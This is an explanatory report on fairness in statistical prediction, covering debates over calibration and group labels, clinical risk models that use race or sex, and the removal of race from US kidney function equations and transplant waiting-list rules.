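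Eidelson agrees in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that the requirement cannot mean giving up generalisation, and argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that it means taking due account of what people's self-defining choices reveal about them. This would explain why a payment history, which the applicant's own choices helped to create, seems a more respectful basis for a decision than race, even if both are statistical.

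Eidelson argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful, and that respect can even require them. An example from Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrates this. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, the same number of past arrests reflects fewer sales by a Black defendant, so a judge who ignores race will misread what the defendant chose to do. On Eidelson's account, a lender that considers the group label along with a full financial record may be treating applicants with respect, but a lender that considers the label and ignores the record is not.

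Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead explains the requirement as a demand for the right kind and amount of evidence about a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Frederick Schauer also argue that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences. For example, airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose much less risk than others. This argument challenges the single standard more directly, because if they are right, fairness doesn't always mean matching treatment to risk. A lender who agreed might give all middle scorers the same answer and accept a lower profit.

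### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Hedden uses the coins to argue that a prediction can be fair with unequal error rates. Hellman thinks calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge then does. Hellman therefore compares the balance between the two kinds of mistake. At the 44% threshold, the invented lender approves 40% of A's defaulters and refuses 10% of its repayers. In B, it approves 5% of defaulters and refuses 70% of repayers. Most of the mistakes favour the applicant in A but not in B.

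Base rates affect this balance, so Hellman treats a difference between groups as a reason for suspicion, not as proof of unfairness. Her preferred remedy is more accurate prediction, with race as an input where it helps. But adding the group label can also make the balance of mistakes more unequal, as in the loan example, where B's middle scorers no longer get loans once the label is added.

Other philosophers question whether calibration deserves its special status. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden according to which morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races, which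 have a history of oppression and influence the features used in a prediction. He claims only that equal error rates are not *always* necessary, so one example is enough for his argument, but it does not show that equal error rates are unimportant for real groups.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. This principle helps to show what the disagreement is about. If actually repaying is what justifies getting a loan, the principle leads to equal opportunity. If it is the chance of repaying, as far as the lender can tell, the principle leads to the single standard. The second reading is easier to apply to an individual decision, because the lender has to choose before anyone knows who will repay.

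Someone who accepts calibration as the test of a fair prediction can still support different thresholds for different groups. Hedden suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to leave the prediction alone and change something else. He compares this to a city that charges all drivers the same congestion fee and cuts taxes for low earners, instead of complicating the fee. For predictions, the changes could include reparations, criminal justice reform or group-specific risk thresholds for bail or loans. Hedden recognises that such measures may be too controversial to adopt, and that a company selling a prediction tool often cannot control how its customers use it. When no other remedy is available, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to alter or abandon a prediction that is fair in itself.

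## Does adding a group label improve predictions for every group?

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend a single standard that allows a group label wherever it makes risk estimates more accurate. Their main example is the sex of criminal defendants.

### Sex and reoffending

In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores. If a judge detains everyone who scores 7 or more, some women go to jail while men with a score of 6, who are more likely to reoffend, go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people without increasing crime.

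Among federal offenders, women were also less likely to reoffend than men with the same risk score. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp of 14,310 federal offenders. All had scores from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps officials decide who needs intensive services after conviction and does not use sex as an input. The score predicted rearrest well for both sexes, but among people with a "moderate" score, the chance of reoffending was 37% for women and 52% for men. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely for a violent one.

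A sex-neutral estimate is less accurate for women than for men because there are fewer women. If women made up 15% of the people with moderate scores, the estimated chance of rearrest for everyone would be about 50%, which is 2 percentage points too low for men and 13 too high for women. A race label would have added much less to this tool, since a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white offenders.

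Criminal history also predicts returns to prison differently for women and men. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Public Safety Impact of Womens Sentencing* (2025) reports that women with four prior prison admissions return to prison about as often as men with two. All these figures depend on arrests or returns to prison, so some of the difference could come from police or courts treating women more leniently. But the gap in the federal study was widest for violent crime, where arrests are thought to reflect offending most accurately.

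The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores men and women with separate tools in a system called PATTERN. People with lower scores can earn five extra days of credit a month, so the scores affect how soon they can leave prison. According to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022), researchers developed PATTERN with data on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) checked it on people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. Despite the separate tools for each sex, those for general reoffending still overstated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, among both men and women.

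### The fair use conditions

A label can make predictions better on average and worse for some of the people who supply it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for what they call the "fair use" of group labels. Let $h_0$ be a generic model, trained without the labels, and let $h_g$ be the attribute-aware model when it receives the label $g$. If $R_g$ is the error rate among members of group $g$, the conditions are

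$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}) \quad \text{for all groups } g, g'.$$

The "rationality" condition requires that a group do no worse than it would if nobody's label were used. The "envy-freeness" condition requires that a group do no worse than it would if its members reported a different label. If either condition fails for a group, its members can expect better predictions by withholding their label or lying about it.

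Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a model that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained it with and without labels for age and sex, using data from 1,152 patients.

| Group | Patients | Error without labels | Error with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
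| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| **All** | **1,152** | **20.4%** | **19.4%** |

The labels reduced the overall error rate by one percentage point, but they raised the rate by 2.6 points for women over 60 and 2.8 points for men under 30. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss these increases and conclude that the labels had helped. The increases amount to only about three extra mistakes among the older women and one or two among the younger men. The researchers report the same effects in patients they had kept out of the training data.

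### How a label can make predictions worse

One cause is a model that is too simple for the pattern in the data. In an invented example from the same paper, 25 young men and 25 older women have the outcome, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A generic model predicts "no" for everybody and makes 50 mistakes. An attribute-aware model starts with a score of $b$, adds $a$ for being young and $f$ for being female, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. To be right about the older men, young men and older women, it needs

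$$b < 0, \qquad b + a > 0, \qquad b + f > 0.$$

Therefore $f$ is positive, so a young woman's score, $b + a + f$, must be above zero too. The model now misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the generic model classified correctly. But it makes 24 mistakes in total, down from 50, so standard training methods will select it. A young woman could get the right prediction by claiming to be an older man, so the model fails both conditions.

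A separate adjustment for each combination of age and sex would solve this problem, but would not help if the other features predict different outcomes in different groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a high value of some feature always means "yes" in the majority group and "no" in the minority group. A linear model gives the feature one weight for everybody, so it cannot do better than chance in both groups at once, even if it receives the group label.

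Developers can also cause harm by how they choose between models. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two diagnostic tests, and each works well for a different group. If it picks the test with the lower overall error rate, it will tend to pick the one that works well for the larger group.

### Tests on clinical data

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained nine attribute-aware models on each of six sets of medical records. The usual method, logistic regression with a separate adjustment for each characteristic, produced a statistically significant failure of fair use for at least one group in four of the six datasets. They used a lenient 10% significance level and compared many groups, so some of these failures may be due to chance. None of the methods they tried for including the labels prevented failures in every dataset.

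They also examined a model that predicts which patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. The data covered 2,066 critically ill patients on a continuous form of dialysis, about half of whom died. Adding labels for sex and race (white, Black or other) reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%. The error rate fell most for white men, by 8.1 points, but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" category. Predictions for men in the "other" category would have been more accurate if they had reported their race as either white or Black.

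Including the labels reduced the error rate for Black women by 3.5 points, which met the first condition, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. A model trained only on Black women had an error rate 33 points below that of the generic model. The fair use conditions compare a group's predictions only with the alternatives that the developer has considered, so a model can pass when all the alternatives are bad.

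Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it: the generic model, the attribute-aware model or a model trained on that group alone. Using the generic model for Black men and men in the "other" category removes the harm to them, and the hospital could then stop asking men about their race. It would need to check the results on new patients, because the test sample contained only about 410 people across six groups, and picking the best of three models in a small sample tends to exaggerate how well it performs.

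### Separate models for each group

Training a separate model for each group lets each feature's weight differ between groups. Dwork and colleagues call this "decoupling", and their method allows developers to combine it with a fairness criterion. For each group, the method trains several classifiers that approve different numbers of people. It then picks one classifier per group to minimise a joint loss, which might put a weight of $\lambda$ on the overall error rate and $1-\lambda$ on the differences between the groups' approval rates. By choosing $\lambda$, the developer has to state how much accuracy to give up for more equal approval rates.

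Using one model for all groups can increase prediction error, even when the model receives the group label. For linear models and decision trees of limited size, there are provably populations in which the best single model's average loss is at least 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of the best set of separate models. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) compares separate models with a single model that never receives the label. It constructs a population in which any such single model's predictions are off by at least 0.5 on average in one of the groups. These are worst cases, and real groups usually have more in common.

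In practice, the main drawback of separate models is that each has less data to train on. Suppose a developer wanted to predict violent reoffending using the 2019 releases in the PATTERN review. About 6,600 of the 35,136 men were rearrested for violence within three years, but only about 280 of the 5,157 women were. About 250 of the women were Native American. If they were rearrested for violence at the average rate for women, a separate model for Native American women would have only about 14 cases of reoffending in its training data.

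In medical tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, adding group labels made predictions more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was than a generic model's, for patients outside the training data. A negative number means the error rate was higher.

| Data | Patients | One model, adjusted for each group: everyone | One model: worst-affected group | Separate models: everyone | Separate models: worst-affected group |
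|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −9.9 | 2.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | −0.7 | −7.8 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU database | 1,341 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, by age and HIV status | 7,797 | 0.0 | −12.2 | 0.4 | −23.3 |
| Intensive care, by age and sex | 25,366 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 3.2 | −0.6 |

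Separate models improved the average in five of the six datasets, but in four they raised one group's error rate by about 8 points or more. They were safest in two of the larger datasets, where the groups were defined by age and sex. In the dataset of 7,797 intensive care patients, grouped by age and HIV status, the worst result probably reflects a shortage of HIV-positive patients to learn from.

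A developer can reduce the shortage of data by borrowing information from other groups, a technique called transfer learning. Dwork and colleagues tried decoupling with transfer learning on 47 public datasets and found that it improved results much more often than it harmed them. But they had no real group labels, so they used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset instead. They also say it is unclear how finely to divide people into groups.

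Small groups make it harder to check for harm. With six groups, a full fair use test takes 6 comparisons with the generic model and 30 between pairs of labels. Confirming a gain of 1 percentage point takes about four times as many people as confirming a gain of 2, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain.

### When people want something other than accuracy

The fair use conditions assume that everybody wants the most accurate prediction, but loan applicants often don't. When the hypothetical lender added the group label to its score and required a 42% chance of repayment, it stopped lending to B's middle scorers. If approval counts as a prediction that someone will repay, the change lowered the error rate in B from 30.5% to 24.5% and left it at 25% in A. Neither group would get more accurate predictions by reporting the other label, so the lender meets both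 conditions. But middle scorers in B who wanted a loan would have been better off claiming to belong to A.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" when one answer is better for the person than the other. Their examples include predictions used to decide on loans, jail and the allocation of donor organs. A prediction that helps a patient decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is non-polar, since the patient gains nothing from an estimate that is too high or too low. Paulus and Kent argue that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from extending objections about polar predictions to non-polar ones, where those objections don't apply.

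### Can more information harm a patient?

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), and since 2019 medical societies have removed race from several of the best known. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) argue that leaving race out will generally make patients of every race worse off.

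Their argument works for any information that helps to predict illness. Suppose treating a patient who has a disease is worth 1 unit of health, and every treatment costs $c$ units, counting side effects and expense. Treating someone whose chance of having the disease is $p$ is then worth $p - c$ on average, so a doctor should treat when $p$ is above $c$. If $p_z$ is the risk for patients with the same medical record and race $z$, then

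$$E[\max(p_z - c,\ 0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[p_z] - c,\ 0),$$

where $E$ is the average over the races. The left side is the value of deciding separately for each race, and the right side is the value of making one decision for all.

For example, let $c$ be 7.5%, and suppose half the patients with a certain record have a 6% risk and half have a 12% risk. A doctor who does not know which half a patient belongs to estimates a 9% risk and treats everyone, for an average gain of 1.5 units per 100 patients. A doctor who does know treats only the high-risk half and gains 2.25. The extra 0.75 comes from not treating the low-risk patients, for whom treatment does more harm than good. If the two risks were 8% and 10%, both doctors would treat everyone and the label would add no benefit. Manski and colleagues show that the gain from the label always equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied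 by the average benefit of that change to those patients.

The proof holds whether or not race causes disease or has any biological meaning. Race still improves the estimate if it predicts illness only because racism has made some people poorer or more stressed. Manski and colleagues extend their model to include an earlier period in which society can prevent illness, for instance through a higher minimum wage. They conclude that such policies may be well worth pursuing, but that a doctor seeing a patient today should still use all the available information.

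This result is consistent with the finding that labels made predictions worse for some groups. Manski and colleagues assume that doctors know the true risk for each race, while Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models that had to estimate it from limited data. An estimate for Black men can harm them on average only if it is inaccurate. Manski and colleagues also assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient, and that treating one patient does not affect another.

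### How many decisions change?

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured the gain from including race in risk predictions for three diseases. They took established risk models that use race and created race-free versions by averaging each person's predictions over the racial groups. The race-free versions were often badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer.

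But few decisions changed. The benefits in the table are in the units above, where 1 is the value of treating or screening someone who has the disease.

| Disease | Risk at which doctors intervene | Patients with the same decision either way | Benefit per 10,000 people without race | Added by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
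| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Most patients are far enough from the threshold that a better estimate wouldn't change their treatment. Those whose treatment would change are usually close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal. Treating a patient with an 8% risk when the threshold is 7.5% is worth only 0.005 units, so it takes 200 such decisions to gain one unit. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases.

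The gain is larger when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, the threshold would rise to about 12%, and a patient just above it who missed out would lose 0.045 units, nine times as much. Using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 gained without it. But rationing also makes the prediction polar, because a Black patient who moves up the list takes somebody else's place.

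These results assume that the models that use race are correct, so they show how useful race would be if it worked as intended. A real race-free model might also do better than an averaged one, since its developers could replace race with other information. Some evidence from practice suggests that estimates can change without affecting care. When Stanford's hospitals adopted a kidney equation without race, Black patients' estimated kidney function fell, but referrals to specialists did not meaningfully change, according to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024).

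### When one group's records are less reliable

With race labels, a model can also weight other information by how reliable it is for each group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied this with family history of colorectal cancer. Doctors may fail to ask Black patients about it, or the patients may not know, so "no family history" on a Black patient's record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

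The study used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report a relative with the cancer (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed it slightly more often. A reported family history multiplied the odds of getting the cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants but made almost no difference among Black participants.

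The researchers then compared a race-blind model with one that had two race terms, one for being Black and one for being Black *and* having a family history. The table shows the number by which each model multiplies a person's odds, compared with a white person who has the same other risk factors and no known family history.

| | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
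| White, family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model relied too little on family history for white people and too much for Black people. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Adding race improved calibration for both groups. It also raised the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so it would probably give more Black patients access to screening. It barely improved the model's ranking of Black participants by risk, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.608 to 0.611.

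Unreliable family histories may not fully explain Black participants' higher risk, which could also come from worse access to care or from their environment. But the pattern remained when Zink and colleagues took education, income and health insurance into account. A single adjustment for race would have missed part of this pattern, because the adjustment has to differ between people with and without a family history.

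### The critics' answers

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that race adjustments may direct more attention and resources to white patients. One tool they criticise is FRAX, which estimates the risk of breaking a bone and has separate American versions for Black, Caucasian, Hispanic and Asian patients. It gives Black patients a lower estimated risk than otherwise similar patients of other races, which could lead doctors to undertreat them. Kanis and colleagues, cited by Manski and colleagues, reply that accurate predictions help reveal which patients are not getting the treatment they need. If the lower risk is real, treating more Black patients would expose some to side effects for little benefit, so the objection is strongest where there is reason to doubt the data.

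Biased outcome data are a particular problem for Manski and colleagues' argument. Suppose two groups of equal size each have a 10% risk of a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and only 60% in the other. A model trained on diagnoses, with race as an input, will estimate the risks at 9% and 6%. If the threshold for treatment is 7%, the second group will go untreated because doctors missed more of its cases in the past. Without race, the model will estimate 7.5% for everyone, which is still too low but leads to the right decision. A race term can therefore correct for poor records of a risk factor, as in the study of family history, but it can lead to worse decisions when the disease itself is poorly recorded. Coots and colleagues and Zink and colleagues both acknowledge this.

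The same problem can arise when a model predicts what doctors will do. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, with and without race as an input. It warns that including race may lead to underestimates for some groups, and suggests that race may be better used to check a model for unfairness than to make predictions.

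Other critics object to what race stands for in these models. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, write that algorithms using race as a proxy for biological differences have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They recommend a "race-aware" approach, which considers structural racism and people's social and environmental circumstances. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that a race term can act as a "smoke screen", making health differences look like fixed facts about people and distracting from the causes of those differences.

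One response is to measure those causes directly. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes finding individual characteristics that explain the differences between groups, building models that use them instead of race, and testing these models against the race-adjusted versions on other populations. Manski and colleagues would accept such a replacement, since race adds nothing once better measures capture everything it predicts. They disagree with critics who would remove race before those measures are available.

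Manski and his co-authors challenge critics to explain why the social benefit of leaving race out is larger than the harm to patients' care. Their model counts only patients' health and the costs of care, so it leaves out any effect of racial adjustment on how doctors think about race. If Coots and colleagues are right that including race improves statin decisions by about 2 units per 10,000 people, even a modest harm from that effect could outweigh the gain. The harm would have to be much larger to justify leaving race out when treatment is scarce and Black patients stand to gain 80 units.

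## How did race enter kidney function scores, and what happened when it was removed?

In 2021, two leading American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function. The national transplant system then tried to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost under the old formula. Few other medical scores have such good records of the effects of including race and then removing it.

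### What the score estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors state it in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Under the international guidelines cited in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023), a GFR below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, a patient below 30 should see a kidney specialist, and a patient at 20 or below can join the transplant waiting list.

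To measure GFR directly, staff infuse a substance that the kidneys remove and time how quickly it disappears. This is slow, costly and invasive (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*), so laboratories usually measure creatinine instead. This waste product comes mostly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly.

But a high creatinine level can have other causes. Muscular people produce more creatinine, a diet rich in protein can raise it, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without affecting GFR. Equations for estimated GFR (eGFR) use age and sex to account for some of these differences, and for two decades American equations also used race.

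### The 1999 and 2009 equations

The first of these equations came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, a trial of low-protein diets. In 1999 its researchers fitted a formula to data from 1,070 patients and tested it on another 558. Mohottige and colleagues report that study staff had assigned each patient's ethnicity by skin colour, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" patients as white. Among patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex, those recorded as Black had more creatinine in their blood. After a simplification in 2000 and a recalibration in 2006, the equation was

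$$\text{eGFR} = 175 \times S^{-1.154} \times \text{age}^{-0.203} \times 0.742\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.212\ [\text{if Black}],$$

where $S$ is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre.

In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black, and published a more accurate equation:

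$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}].$$

Here $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. As creatinine rises, the two creatinine terms make the estimate fall at different rates below and above $\kappa$. The multiplier of 1.159 means that Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than other participants' at the same creatinine, age and sex.

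The 2009 equation gives a 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 an eGFR of 18.0 if he is recorded as not Black, and he can join the transplant list. If he is recorded as Black, his estimate is 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and he cannot join until his unadjusted estimate falls to 17.3, since 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20, or until he starts dialysis. For a patient whose unadjusted estimate falls by 1.5 a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 1.8 years.

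### Why were Black patients' creatinine levels higher?

The 1999 researchers pointed to earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average than white people. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies recruited whoever was convenient and lacked validated ways to measure muscle.

Many people at the time saw the adjustment as progress. The 1999 equation was more accurate than the older Cockcroft-Gault equation in a group of Black patients with high blood pressure. Cockcroft-Gault, from 1976, was based on 249 Canadian men whose race was not reported. In The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), David Jones, a Harvard professor and co-author of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, calls many race-adjusted tools "a well-intentioned progressive effort" and says people did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

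Williams, a critic of the decision to remove race, points out that researchers calculated the multiplier from measured GFR, not from a theory about muscle, so it could be accurate even if the muscle explanation were wrong. He also thinks that explanation is right. In a French study by Stehlé and colleagues, the area of muscle on a scan of the lower back accounted for almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. Hsu and colleagues had found that the difference remained after they adjusted for muscle, but they estimated muscle from the body's electrical resistance, which Williams considers too inaccurate. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* cites another American analysis, in which adding measures of body composition reduced the correction for ethnicity from 20% to 3.3%.

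If muscle is the cause, race is a stand-in for it that fails outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues report that the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and that the multiplier greatly overestimated kidney function in people of African ancestry in Europe. Williams replies that Black people in those African countries have less muscle than Black Americans. Their fat-free mass averages about 47 kilograms, compared with 58.6 for Black Americans. This is a reasonable defence of the multiplier as an American average, but it implies that the equation will overestimate kidney function in a Black American with less muscle than average.

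The multiplier means that the same creatinine level goes with a higher GFR in Black people, not that they have healthier kidneys on average. Williams is right that some critics misread the equation when they found it absurd to give higher estimates to Black Americans, who develop kidney failure over three times as often as white Americans.

### The race-free equation of 2021

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the use of race in kidney function scores. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* describes how the task force narrowed 26 possible approaches to five. Some hospitals had already chosen the simplest option, keeping the 2009 equation but dropping the race multiplier, so everyone received the non-Black value.

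The task force instead recommended an equation from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They returned to the data behind the 2009 equation and fitted it again without the race label:

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}].$$

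The values of $\kappa$ are the same as before, and $\alpha$ is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 59-year-old man gets an eGFR of 19.3 whatever his race, so he can join the transplant list.

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 other people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table shows the median error in each group, in the usual units of GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Difference between groups |
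|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

None of the three equations is calibrated within groups. The 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function. The 2021 equation underestimates it, and also overestimates other patients' kidney function, which the 2009 equation hardly did. Judging by these figures, a multiplier of about 1.1 would have given the two groups similar errors, so the old adjustment seems to have been too large rather than wholly mistaken.

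### Why the error moves between groups

A single equation has to compromise when the same creatinine level goes with a different GFR in each group. Suppose Black people's GFR is 1.159 times that of other people with the same creatinine, age and sex, and let $p$ be the share of Black people in the data. If nothing else in the equation changes, the best compromise multiplies the non-Black value by

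$$1.159^{\,p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.315, as in the 2009 data, this is 1.048. The equation is then about 5% too high for non-Black people and 10% too low for Black people. If half of the participants were Black, it would be 8% too high for non-Black people and 7% too low for Black people. Recruiting more Black participants therefore makes the estimates more accurate for Black patients and less accurate for everyone else, but the two errors, expressed as multiplicative factors, still have a ratio of 1.159.

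Inker and colleagues confirmed this by weighting their data as if Black people made up anything from 0% to 100% of participants. The error in each group changed, but the difference between the groups did not. (The real refit also altered the terms for age, sex and creatinine, so the effect varies between patients. The 59-year-old man's unadjusted estimate rose by 7%.)

Errors for individuals are much larger than these group averages. For every creatinine equation tested, 10% to 15% of estimates differed from the measured value by at least 30%. The equations put only 59% to 69% of people in the right kidney function category. Inker and colleagues consider this accurate enough for many clinical purposes, but they warn that a consistent error in one group could lead to consistent differences in care.

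The test also provides little evidence of how accurate the equations are for Black patients near the transplant threshold of 20, where the stakes are highest, because only 14 of its 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

### Cystatin C

Laboratories can reduce the problem by measuring cystatin C instead of creatinine. The kidneys also filter this protein from the blood, but its level depends less on muscle and diet. The CKD-EPI equation for cystatin C alone has never included race. In the tests by Inker and colleagues, its median error was close to zero in both groups, although its estimates for individuals were no more reliable than those from creatinine.

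Using both substances gave the best results, because their errors have different causes and partly cancel. With the combined equation without race, more than 90% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of measured GFR, and 67% to 71% of people were in the right category. The groups' errors also differed less than with creatinine alone. Manski and colleagues would accept a better measurement like this as a replacement for race.

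According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, the task force chose a creatinine equation for routine use because the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available.

### Who gained and lost a diagnosis?

Because most Americans are not Black, a small change in the estimates for non-Black adults affects many people. Williams cites a projection that the 2021 equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults and move another 4.59 million to a less severe stage. It would add the diagnosis for 434,000 Black adults and move 584,000 to a more severe stage. Survey data from Inker and colleagues imply a smaller overall change, from 29.6 million American adults with the disease to 26.9 million.

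Williams objects that the new equation helps Black patients by withholding diagnoses from others. The validation results partly support him. The 2009 equation was nearly right for non-Black people, so many of those who lost a diagnosis probably did have a GFR below 60. But doctors make the most serious decisions at the lower thresholds, which fewer people crossed. Someone whose estimate rises from 58 to 61 has mild disease under the old equation and none under the new one, but may need much the same care either way.

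Inker and colleagues expect both benefits and harms for Black patients, because lower estimates could lead to earlier treatment but also to diagnoses in people whose kidneys are healthy. Williams doubts that the new equation finds much disease that doctors had missed, and interprets studies of later kidney failure and death as evidence against it.

Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients, which he expects to give the smallest errors in both groups. Inker and colleagues reply that two categories cannot represent the variety within and between racial groups. A more practical objection is that the equation combining creatinine and cystatin C already achieves most of the accuracy Williams wants without using race. The case for his proposal is strongest in clinics that can measure only creatinine.

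### Giving back time on the transplant list

American patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and time on the list raises their priority. On 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, banned equations that include race. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that hospitals could use any formula without a race variable.

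This did not help people whom the old equations had already delayed, so a second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. *Implementation notice*, from the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), gave hospitals a year to find the Black candidates on their lists who had lost waiting time and apply for corrections. A candidate qualified if an old test showed an eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it. Only candidates recorded as Black could qualify, because the old equations had raised only their estimates, so the remedy is itself attribute-aware.

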